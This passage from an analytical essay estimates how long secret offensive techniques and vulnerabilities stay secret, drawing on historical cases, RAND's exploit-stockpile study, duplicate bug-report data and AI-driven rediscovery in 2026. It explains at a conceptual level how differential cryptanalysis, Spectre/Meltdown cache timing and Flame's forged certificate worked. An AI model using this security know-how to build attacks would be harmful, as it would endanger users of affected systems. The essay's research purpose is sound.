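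Using a technique sparingly lowers $u$, but the agency gives up whatever the extra operations would have achieved. PentesterLab notes that the British sometimes left Enigma intelligence unused in the Second World War because acting on it might have revealed to the Germans that their cipher was broken. For a rough check using the model, suppose that $u = 0.02$ comes from 20 operations a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the technique. Halving the operations lengthens the half-life from 9.9 to 11.6 years, but the expected number of operations before the secret is lost falls from 286 to 167. Rationing therefore makes sense only if the operations that go ahead are worth much more than those the agency gives up, as they may be in a war.

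Cover stories reduce what the target learns from each use. Bletchley Park used reconnaissance planes as cover for what it had learned from Enigma. PentesterLab suggests that open-source maintainers could do something similar by presenting security fixes as optimisations or routine cleanups. But users who believe the description have no reason to install the fix quickly, so the story can lengthen the patch gap for the people it is supposed to protect.

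When someone rediscovers a technique, the American government can use a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to forbid them to publish or patent it. In the model, the rediscoverer then becomes one more keeper of the secret. These orders work only on patent applicants within the government's jurisdiction, and they stop those applicants from using their own work. The inventor also learns from the order that the idea is valuable.

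In prepublication review, an agency reads what its current and former staff want to publish. This affects $p$ by catching careless disclosures in submitted manuscripts, but it does not stop people who intend to leak. It also delays publication and makes authors more cautious, including those who had nothing secret to say.

All these measures also give up the chance to defend against the technique. Intel and AMD changed their processors to support W⊕X, and Windows, Mac OS X and Linux adopted it, because the industry thought it a strong protection. An agency that knew it was weaker than that and kept quiet would have left its own country's computers relying on it. The Defense Science Board accepted that governments must restrict information about weaknesses in their own systems, but warned that the restrictions must not stop anyone from recognising or fixing the problem. This is difficult to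 avoid when the secret is a technique, because the engineers who could fix the whole class of flaw are the people who mustn't hear about it. The harm also grows with $r$, because others will soon use a technique that they are likely to find soon.

### Published techniques and AI training data

Researchers who publish a technique now also supply it to AI developers, who train models on text from the public internet. Deleting the original post does not remove the technique from models already trained on it. Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks for IBM's clients, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that this training removes a delay that defenders could use. Six years ago, someone who read about a technique still had to build a test system, work through the failures and acquire some skill. A model now does much of that work.

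Fussell expects researchers to respond by moving their best work to invitation-only channels, and sees early signs of this in conference talks that leave out the code. He thinks techniques would then stay effective for longer, but newcomers would find it harder to learn, and companies that build their defences from public research would have to find private sources. This is one practitioner's forecast, and he gives no figures. The model gives some reason to doubt that such channels would keep a technique secret for long. Even at $p = 0.0001$, a channel with 500 members adds 0.05 a year to the loss rate, as much as rediscovery and use together in the original example, and its members are probably less careful than intelligence officers.

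## How long have secret techniques lasted, and what ended the secrecy?

Secret techniques have taken anywhere from a few months to about four decades to become public. In most well-documented cases, the secrecy ended because someone else worked out the technique independently. The original holder often didn't admit to having had it until years later.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its computer. The US government adopted the cipher IBM designed as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and the other designers already knew a powerful attack that nobody had published. They called it the T attack, and cryptographers now call it differential cryptanalysis.

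DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round adds part of the secret key to half of those bits, without carrying, and looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes. Each table turns six bits into four. An attacker cannot trace a message through even the first round, because the unknown key bits affect every lookup.

Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. Suppose $m$ and $m'$ are the bits of the two messages that go into a table, $k$ is the part of the key that DES adds to them, and $\oplus$ is addition without carrying. Then

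$$(m \oplus k) \oplus (m' \oplus k) = m \oplus m'$$

because adding the same bits twice cancels them out. The attacker therefore knows how the two table inputs differ without knowing the key. He can't be sure how the outputs differ, but he can make a good bet. For DES's first table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and in eight of those pairs the outputs differ by 0010. If the table spread its output differences evenly, only two pairs would. The attacker strings such bets together from round to round, has the target encrypt a huge number of message pairs, and waits for a pair whose encrypted versions differ as he predicted. From that pair he can work out some of the key.

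IBM's defence was to make the attacker's predictions about differences unlikely to hold. In each table, no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference can produce the same output difference. The connections between rounds also spread a small difference across many tables, so the attacker needs more predictions to hold. The attacker's best remaining option involves three neighbouring tables in every second round. The designers arranged the tables to minimise its chance of success, which came to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. An attack that needs this to succeed six times works about once in $234^6$, or $1.6 \times 10^{14}$, tries. Coppersmith gives the same number of messages for the best published attack. The target would have to encrypt over a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker.

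The full DES cipher was public from the start, but IBM kept quiet about the reasons for its design after discussions with the NSA. Coppersmith says that publishing them would have revealed an attack that works against many ciphers, and weakened America's advantage over other countries. Many people took the silence as a sign that DES had a trap door. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of the design rules from the cipher's tables alone, but the attack those rules were meant to resist remained unpublished.

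Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years and became public in stages between 1988 and 1990. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a small Japanese cipher by comparing related messages. A year later Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) used the technique to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC.

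An encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library notes that DES resisted the new attack, differential cryptanalysis, much better than it would have with random tables, a strong hint that IBM had known about the attack. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known. He admitted to strong opinions about the tables, but anyone can check his technical claims by counting pairs in the published versions.

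### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography is a defensive technique, but it also stayed secret for years, and the dates of its rediscovery are known unusually precisely. Before it existed, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, argued in an internal report that they didn't need to.

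*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the idea of nonsecret encryption to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what he had added and could subtract it. Ellis had no practical way to do the same with a cipher. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

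GCHQ had these methods to itself for only a few years. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, which Ellis had described six years earlier, and essentially the same method that Williamson had found two years earlier. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work.

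GCHQ stayed silent for another two decades, then began putting its papers online in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. By then the only secret left was that GCHQ had been first. Diffie accepted that claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. A little had leaked over the years, but nothing that would have helped a rival. Blaze (1997), *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, a mailing-list post about GCHQ's paper by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, mentions that he had occasionally heard intelligence people use the paper's term for the technique, "non-secret encryption".

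### The breaking of Enigma

Polish codebreakers first broke the German military's Enigma in December 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. PentesterLab notes that Britain kept its own success secret for almost 30 years after the war. That secrecy ended in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of the decrypted messages, published *The Ultra Secret* and the British government did not stop him. A Polish book of 1967 and a French one of 1973 had already described the Polish codebreakers' work.

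Around 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park by early 1945. If together they had an even chance of keeping the secret for the next 29 years, each had about a 0.000003 chance of leaking it per year, slightly below the lowest of Grimes's estimates. However, most saw only one step of the work and could not have explained how to break the cipher. If 500 people understood the whole method, the same calculation gives each of them about a 0.00005 chance per year.

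### Reading machines from their emissions

Electrical machines that process text give off faint signals from which someone nearby can sometimes read the text. The American government's cover name for this problem was TEMPEST. NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal article from 1972, explains how Bell Laboratories discovered it by accident during the Second World War. An engineer testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages noticed that an oscilloscope at the far end of the room jumped each time the machine advanced a step. When he looked closely at the jumps, he found he could read the message.

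Bell told the US Army's Signal Corps about the machine's signals, but the Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field. So Bell put engineers in a building in New York, across the street from an Army cipher centre and about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later had recovered about 75% of the text. Bell then built a shielded version of the machine, but it overheated and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control an area 100 feet across around their cipher centres.

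Then the Americans forgot about the problem. When the war ended, most of the people involved went home, and the files were dispersed or destroyed. A thief who had copied Bell's notes in 1944 would still have had the technique after its owner lost it. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem in the same model of machine, reading messages from a quarter of a mile down the line. The NSA's predecessor then began testing other cipher machines and found that every one of them gave off signals.

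The Soviet Union probably knew about the technique by the mid-1950s. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced much less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street from his cipher centre, and it was gone by the next day. In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. The NSA article presents much of this as a list of questions, so the evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to imagine an innocent explanation for all of it.

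The public learned of the risk much later. Someone had mentioned it in the open literature by 1967, but it attracted wide attention only in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed how to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance with a modified television set. Van Eck points out in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that engineers had been studying such emissions for decades and that most countries limited them by law, but the concern was interference with radio and television. The physics had never been secret, but outsiders mainly lacked the idea of using it to eavesdrop.

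The idea had a precedent before 1943. Kuhn notes in *Electromagnetic eavesdropping risks of flat-panel displays* that in 1914 the German army listened to distant field telephones by amplifying the currents the telephones sent through the ground.

### Flame's collision attack

Flame was espionage malware that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a valid digital signature from Microsoft. Such a signature covers only a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. One of Microsoft's licensing services still used the hash function MD5, although researchers had first produced MD5 collisions, or pairs of documents with the same hash, in 2004. The attackers got the service to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then transferred the signature to a second certificate with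 the same hash that let them sign updates.

The Dutch cryptanalyst Marc Stevens had helped publish an attack that could do this. According to his institute, CWI, he first assumed that Flame used it, but then found a variant he had never seen. One of the two certificates is lost, but he had written software that could reconstruct its colliding part from the other. Fillinger and Stevens (2015) later showed in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that this single example was enough to recover most of the attack.

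Flame had been active since at least 2010 and possibly since 2007, so the variant was in use for two to five years. Using the variant exposed it, because the forged certificate was sent with the fake update. Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, said he would expect intelligence agencies to be very reluctant for this reason to put a new technique into malware.

Fillinger and Stevens's analysis makes the decision to use the variant in Flame look less strange. In 2012 Stevens had said that the variant required world-class cryptanalysis. By 2015 he and Fillinger still thought it had taken considerable expertise, but they found no sign of techniques superior to the published ones. Their closest reconstruction needs about $2^{49.3}$ steps, about 27 times as many as the $2^{44.55}$ needed for the public attack, for which free software had been available since 2009. Flame's developers therefore revealed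 very little by using the variant. They also had reason to think that it was safe from analysis, since nobody had yet published a way to reconstruct an attack from a single certificate.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading it. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive from slow memory, it predicts that the check will succeed and reads ahead, possibly past the end of the list and into memory that holds a password. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

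Horn (2018) explains how to recover them. The attacker makes the program load one of two places in memory, depending on one bit of the password. The processor discards the result, but the place it loaded stays in its fast memory, the cache. The attacker then times a read from each place, and the faster one reveals the bit. On one Intel processor, Horn could read protected memory at about 2,000 bytes a second.

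The Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploit processor behavior that dates from the 1990s. Meltdown reads the operating system's memory, and Spectre makes other programs reveal theirs. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, discovered the attacks in April 2017 and reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. Several other people found them during the embargo.

In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Anders Fogh (2018) argues that earlier research had made the discovery likely. Academics had studied leaks through the cache since about 2005, and by the end of 2016 they had shown that processors did more work than necessary on forbidden reads and that processors' predictions leaked information. Fogh compares this research to mapping an uncharted world, where everyone starts from the same published map and so explores the same blank areas. He worked on the idea in hotel rooms and during other people's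 talks, and published a failed attempt in July 2017.

Fogh had suggested the idea in March 2017 to researchers in Graz, Austria, who were busy and very sceptical. Later that year they noticed that programmers from large companies were working extraordinarily hard to get a protective change into Linux. According to the Daily Herald, the programmers did not explain some of what they were doing. The money the companies were spending on the change made Fogh's idea much more plausible. The Graz team concluded that the companies must be hiding a much bigger attack, and went on to find Meltdown.

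The companies had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but the news site The Register published a story on 2 January, and Google gave its own account the next day. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) attributes the early disclosure to public reports and growing speculation, which made exploitation more likely. The embargo had lasted 216 days. *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier, 2018) reports that researchers had found seven more attacks on processors by November.

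An intelligence agency may have known about the flaw for years. Schneier said in *When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "we have no idea" whether the NSA or any foreign country had exploited it.

### What the long-lived secrets had in common

The years in the table run from the first known holder to the publication that made the technique widely known.

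| Technique | First known holder | Public | Years | What ended the secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking Enigma | 1932 | 1974 | 42 | An insider's book, which Britain did not stop |
| Reading machines from emissions | 1943 | 1985 | 42 | Rediscovery (the Soviets probably knew by 1954) |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | Rediscovery |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | Rediscovery |
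| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 | Rediscovery |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 | Rediscovery |
| Flame's MD5 variant | 2010 or earlier | 2012 | 2 to 5 | Use |
| Spectre and Meltdown | April 2017 | January 2018 | 0.75 | Rediscovery, conspicuous patches and press reports |

Few outsiders were looking for the techniques at the top of the table. Hardly any academics studied ciphers in 1974, and DES later gave them one to practise on. By the time of Flame and Spectre, university researchers had been publishing on the same weaknesses for years, and anyone could test an idea on an ordinary computer.

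Public-key cryptography doesn't fit this explanation well. Outside experts were just as scarce, yet they matched GCHQ within a few years. Perhaps they found it sooner because sharing keys was an obvious nuisance for anyone building a network, but luck could also explain the difference. If two secrets have the same constant loss rate, the chance that one lasts at least $k$ times as long as the other is $2/(k+1)$. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret eight times as long as the Diffie–Hellman method, and a gap at least that large would occur 22% of the time even if the two were equally easy to find.

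The long-lived secret techniques were also hard to detect in use. Codebreakers and eavesdroppers, like the listening posts that Swire describes, gave their targets no clue, whereas Flame left its forged certificate behind. IBM used differential cryptanalysis to strengthen a cipher, which made the results public but not the reasoning. It is still unknown whether the NSA also used the technique to read foreign messages.

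The victims also had no good way to test whether anyone was using the technique on them. The German investigators who judged Enigma secure could have sent false messages and watched for a reaction, but British cover stories would have made the result hard to interpret. Similarly, the US Army could measure the signals its own machines emitted but could not tell whether anyone was recording them.

Nobody has shown that a theft or an unauthorised leak ended any of these secrets. In the earlier model's terms, rediscovery seems to have mattered more than the number of people who knew. This is weak evidence, though, because a spy agency that steals a technique has good reason to keep quiet, and nobody has explained how the Soviets learned about emissions.

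### The secrets missing from the table

Hagen's objection to Grimes's sample also applies to the table. It cannot include techniques that are still secret, so it makes the average life look too short. Suppose an agency acquires techniques at a steady pace, and each has the same chance of losing its secrecy each year and stays secret for 30 years on average. After 60 years, about 43% of the techniques are still secret. A historian who averaged the lifetimes of the rest would get about 14 years instead of 30.

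Some signs suggest that such secrets exist. When the NSA released its TEMPEST article in 2007, 35 years after writing it, it withheld most of the text under the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding". Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that after Coppersmith's account of DES appeared, Shamir challenged him to say he had found no stronger attack since, and Coppersmith chose not to answer. His silence proves little, because he had reason not to answer even if he had found no such attack. If he answered whenever the answer was "no", his first refusal would reveal that he had found one.

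There is also some evidence that insiders were not always ahead. Shortly before Coppersmith's paper appeared, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. Coppersmith recalled that the IBM team had designed DES with only a partial safeguard against it. This suggests IBM hadn't fully understood the attack in 1974, but it doesn't show whether the NSA had.

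The table also omits some short-lived secrets. If an agency invents a technique and an academic publishes it three months later, the agency has little reason to mention it. If GCHQ had stayed silent about public-key cryptography, the table would be missing three rows. These omissions make the average look too long, and nobody knows how far they offset the opposite bias from secrets that are still kept.

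The same problem makes it hard to tell whether techniques now stay secret for less time than they used to, as Swire's argument about the declining half-life of secrets suggests. Flame and Spectre are at the bottom of the table, but a technique first held in 2010 could not yet have stayed secret for 42 years. If an agency discovered something as good as differential cryptanalysis that year and keeps it secret for as long as IBM did, it will not become public until 2026.

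## How long does a single vulnerability stay secret?

Secrecy is easier to study for single vulnerabilities than for techniques, because researchers have discovery dates for thousands of vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities in a private stockpile that RAND examined for its 2017 study stayed secret for about seven years on average. Public bug reports suggest that rediscovery is much faster, since a second person reported up to a fifth of serious vulnerabilities within three months. These figures predate AI models that can find vulnerabilities on their own, and evidence from 2026 suggests that rediscovery has since become more common.

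### One private stockpile

The stockpile belonged to a group that writes exploits, many of which governments use. RAND calls the group BUSBY to hide its identity. The group's records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes per exploit searching the web for signs that anyone else had published the underlying vulnerability. By March 2016, outsiders had published 75 of the vulnerabilities. In six of these cases, they had only described the bug, for example on a mailing list, and may not have realised that it affected security. BUSBY had published another eight itself.

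Averaging only those 75 lifetimes would give too low a figure, as it would for techniques that are no longer secret. RAND instead used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Suppose that $n_i$ vulnerabilities are still secret and under observation just before age $t_i$, and that $d_i$ of them become public at that age. The estimated chance that a vulnerability stays secret beyond age $t$ is

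$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

A vulnerability that BUSBY found in 2012 and that was still secret in 2016 counts towards $n_i$ up to the age of four and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when it will become public.

For the 127 exploits with a clear status and usable dates, the chance of staying secret fell to one half after 5.07 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. To get an average, RAND had to extend the survival curve beyond the end of the records, assuming the same risk of discovery every year. This gave 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. The interval shows how uncertain the average is, but the study's summary wrongly describes it as the time that any given exploit is likely to live. At least half of the exploits have lifetimes outside it.

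No characteristic of a vulnerability reliably predicted how long it would last. Those in open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average and those in closed software 6.9, although anyone can read open-source code. However, the sample was too small to reveal anything but large differences. BUSBY also bought nine vulnerabilities from outsiders. Seven of these became public, after an average of only 1.4 years. Perhaps the sellers had found flaws that were easier to find, or had also sold them to other people, but nine cases are too few to tell.

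The average of 6.9 years may be too low for vulnerabilities like BUSBY's. Between 20 and 30 exploits were missing from the data because current operations made them too sensitive to include, and those were presumably still secret. RAND also excluded 21 exploits for vulnerabilities that programmers had unknowingly removed when they rewrote the code. Such a vulnerability is still secret, but its exploit no longer works on the latest version.

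More than one party may know about a vulnerability that is missing from the public record. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's vulnerabilities and kept quiet, the web searches would have missed the discovery. RAND would have liked to compare BUSBY's stockpile with a rival's, but could only compare it with what was public. The 6.9 years is therefore an estimate of how long a vulnerability stays out of public view, and the time for which only one party knows about it may be much shorter.

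### Two rates from the same records

RAND also estimated that outsiders discover 5.76% of a stockpile in a year. That rate is hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years. If it were constant and the only source of loss, the average vulnerability would last about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a loss of 13.5% a year.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how the study calculated the 5.76%. It took the median of the percentages of the stockpile lost each year, so a few very bad years had little effect. There must have been some such years, because the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median. The median becomes misleading over shorter periods. It is 0.87% for 90-day periods, which would compound to only about 3.5% a year, and zero for 30-day periods, because BUSBY lost nothing in most of them.

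The two calculations also appear to use different sets of exploits. The yearly one seems to include exploits whose vulnerabilities had disappeared when code was rewritten and those whose status was uncertain, while the lifetime calculation excludes both. The 5.76% figure best describes the loss in a typical year. Someone planning for a decade should allow for a rate closer to 13.5%.

### Duplicate bug reports

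In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris measured rediscovery by counting how often different people reported the same vulnerability to its vendor. They used records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. They counted only vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium severity.

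| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct those in the first version of the paper, for which the team relied on a "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database. Some of those duplicates came from one person reporting a bug twice or from Google's automated fuzzing system finding it twice. Removing such cases and rechecking the Firefox records lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also combined the rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile, and suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the American government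 was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this from the revision because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of vulnerability it holds.

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. Heartbleed had been in the library for years when two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. A person connected with the project also told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may publish a patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

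All four rates cover rediscovery only between the first report and the patch, because hardly anyone reports a vulnerability again once a patch is out. For Android, the share of vulnerabilities with a second report reached 13.9% after one month and 20.2% after three, but only 21.9% after a year. Chrome's rose from 6.9% after one month to 9.5% after three and 10.2% after a year. The increases may have slowed because the remaining vulnerabilities were hard to find, or because people stopped reporting vulnerabilities that Google had fixed. Herr and colleagues describe their results as annual rates, but a vulnerability that Google patched after five weeks had only those five weeks to be reported again.

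Earlier estimates were mostly lower. In 2005 Andy Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for vulnerabilities credited to more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give his rate as just under 8% in one part of their paper and 6.84% in another. Ozment warned that some of the people Microsoft credited may have worked together, and that he could observe rediscovery only for a short time. In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found a rate of 4.6% for Chrome. The bounty company Bugcrowd reported much higher rates from its own records, with 16.9% for the most severe vulnerabilities and 28.1% for the next tier down.

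### Why the figures differ

BUSBY's researchers selected vulnerabilities they could turn into working exploits. About 60% were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. RAND suggests that groups like BUSBY may find different vulnerabilities from public bug hunters partly because they use different methods, since reading code by hand often turns up flaws that fuzzing misses. Bug hunters also tend to look in the same places as one another, because they use similar tools and many work on products with bounties.

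News about one vulnerability can lead many people to examine the same code. The Android records begin in July 2015, when a security company announced several serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files. Researchers then found more flaws in Stagefright, and several of these account for some of the duplicates. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that such discoveries are not strictly independent. Android's rate of 21.9% therefore partly reflects the effect of this publicity. A stockpiled vulnerability gets no such publicity unless someone finds a different flaw nearby.

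These differences suggest that the right figure depends on the stockpile. A government with carefully chosen vulnerabilities in obscure or closed products can expect to lose them at a rate close to BUSBY's. It should expect faster losses if most of its stockpile is in phones and browsers that thousands of bounty hunters examine.

The NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers published offer a small check on these estimates. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and that it already had a patch. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, though with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

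In their 2012 study, Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks surge after disclosure. They also measured how long attackers had been using the same 18 vulnerabilities before disclosure, by searching records from 11 million computers for malicious files that predated it. The average was 312 days.

This average is much shorter than BUSBY's 6.9 years, but it counts from the first recorded attack. Attackers may have known about a vulnerability long before then, or first used it on computers outside the sample. All 18 vulnerabilities eventually became public, so the study omits any that attackers were still using in secret. The study does show that attackers can sometimes use a vulnerability for many months without it becoming public. The exploit writers RAND interviewed also didn't believe they had ever lost an exploit because a customer used it, although customers rarely tell them how they use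 one.

In BUSBY's records, outsiders published 75 vulnerabilities and rewrites removed 21. Publication would still be more common even if all 24 of the uncertain cases were rewrites. The interviewees, however, thought that most of their exploits stopped working when a vendor rewrote the code, and that rediscovery was less common.

### Fifty vulnerabilities after five years

Small differences in the yearly rediscovery rate compound over time. Suppose an agency has 50 vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, and each has a probability $q$ of being rediscovered in each period. After $t$ periods, the agency can expect $50(1-q)^t$ of them to still be exclusive.

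| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Still exclusive after one year | Still exclusive after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% a year | 47 | 37 |
| 13.5% a year | 43 | 24 |
| 20% a year | 40 | 16 |
| 20% every 90 days | 20 | 0.5 |

The top two rows use BUSBY's typical year and its average lifetime. The other rows use two interpretations of the Android figure. After five years, the agency still has 16 vulnerabilities to itself if about a fifth are rediscovered each year, but probably none if rediscovery continues at the pace of the first three months.

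The last row is an extrapolation, and it is probably too pessimistic for the period before AI discovery because it assumes that all 50 vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. If instead 12 are easy, with an 80% chance of rediscovery every 90 days, and the other 38 are as hard as BUSBY's in a typical year, the agency still loses about ten, or 20%, in the first 90 days. But nearly all of those are easy ones, and after five years it has about 28 left. The Android records are consistent with either assumption, because patches ended the observation too early to distinguish them.

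The rate also determines how much work it takes to maintain a stockpile. To keep 50 exclusive vulnerabilities, the agency needs about three new ones a year at an annual rate of 5.7%, ten at 20%, and about 41 at 20% every 90 days. BUSBY's records list at most 29 new vulnerabilities in any one year, so a group of that size could have kept up with the two lower rates but not the highest.

All this assumes that the agency knows which vulnerabilities it has lost. If a rival finds one and keeps it secret, the agency will still count it as exclusive.

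### Rediscovery since AI models began finding vulnerabilities

BUSBY's data end in 2016, and the bug reports that Herr and colleagues studied end in 2017. The people in these studies used automated tools such as fuzzers, but a person still had to understand the results and write any exploit. AI models can now do much of both. They also make the same skills available to many people at once, which is likely to increase rediscovery even if no individual finder is better than BUSBY's researchers.

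Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a 2026 announcement about its bug bounty, put the number of duplicate reports at 15 times the number in 2023. Google attributes changes in vulnerability reporting to AI, which people now use to find vulnerabilities and write the reports. The announcement doesn't give the total number of reports, so it doesn't show whether duplicates make up a larger share of them than in 2023.

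A simple calculation gives a figure in between. If finders pick vulnerabilities at random from the same large pool, the number of duplicates grows with the square of the number of reports. Four times as many reports would then produce about 16 times as many duplicates, but the chance of someone else reporting a given vulnerability would be only about four times as high. Real finders don't choose at random, and some of Google's duplicates may concern trivial bugs, so this is only a rough guide to what the fifteenfold increase might mean.

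In some cases, several people have found the same flaw within days or weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how, in April 2026, Cloudflare security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop without paying. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A person who sorts incoming reports said that once someone had found a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrived within days.

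Anand asks how many others found the flaw and stayed quiet, given that so many honest people reported it. The case shows that widespread rediscovery can happen quickly, but not how often it does. Anand chose it because it was striking, and people rarely write about flaws that only they reported. A shop that can be tricked into giving away its goods is also an obvious target. The shop's server accepted, without checking, whatever message the customer's computer sent back about the payment. That mistake is much easier to spot than most of the flaws that intelligence agencies keep.

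The Linux vulnerability Dirty Frag shows how quickly an embargo can now fail. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so they could prepare patches together. Other people published details within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. According to The Decoder, these people had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability.

Dirty Frag is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than this suggests, because a similar vulnerability called Copy Fail had become public about a week earlier. Like the Stagefright announcement, it showed everyone where to look. Kim had also submitted his patches in public, so the person who broke the embargo could have found the flaw by reading them. Users were exposed either way, but if an embargo fails because of a public patch, a stockpiling agency can learn little from it about vulnerabilities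 for which nobody has written a patch.

Organisations that find many vulnerabilities have also concluded that rediscovery is more likely. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes that AI has increased the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, discover the same bug. She works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, which now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic gave a similar assessment three days later, on 16 November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company considers vulnerabilities found by one model increasingly likely to be found by another. Disclosure norms had assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that independent rediscovery was unlikely, and Anthropic said that "neither assumption holds today." Both organisations are acting on this view by shortening their disclosure deadlines,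 but neither gave a measured rate of rediscovery in its statement.

How Project Zero's faster pace affects the rediscovery rate depends on how many vulnerabilities there are to find. Suppose a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities that a skilled team could find, and the team finds three a year at random. Its chance of finding a particular one within a year is 0.3%. If it finds three a week, the chance is about 16%. But AI may also let the team find vulnerabilities that it never could have found before. If that raises the total to 10,000, the chance is only about 1.6%.

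Older stockpiles probably benefit less from this dilution. People found those vulnerabilities without modern AI, so many should be relatively easy for a model to find. Having stayed secret for a long time also gives a vulnerability little protection once the rediscovery rate has risen, as the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw shows. If that rate rises to 20% every 90 days, an agency can expect to lose half of its exclusive vulnerabilities in about nine months, regardless of how long it has held them.

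It is unclear whether severe vulnerabilities are less likely to be rediscovered than minor ones. Bugcrowd's older figures suggest they were, since vulnerabilities in its most severe category drew duplicate reports less often than those in the next category down. Silvanovich argues that severity affects only the harm to users, not the chance that an attacker will find the vulnerability. The two claims aren't directly comparable, because Bugcrowd's figures cover people who report vulnerabilities, whereas Silvanovich is talking about attackers.

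Researchers can measure the overlap between AI models more directly by giving different models the same code. If one model finds 40 vulnerabilities, another finds 50, and 10 appear in both sets, the second has rediscovered a quarter of what the first found. Testing each model several times would also show how often it rediscovers its own findings, which matters because an attacker may use the same model as the defender. The results would still depend on the instructions, computing budget and code the researchers chose.

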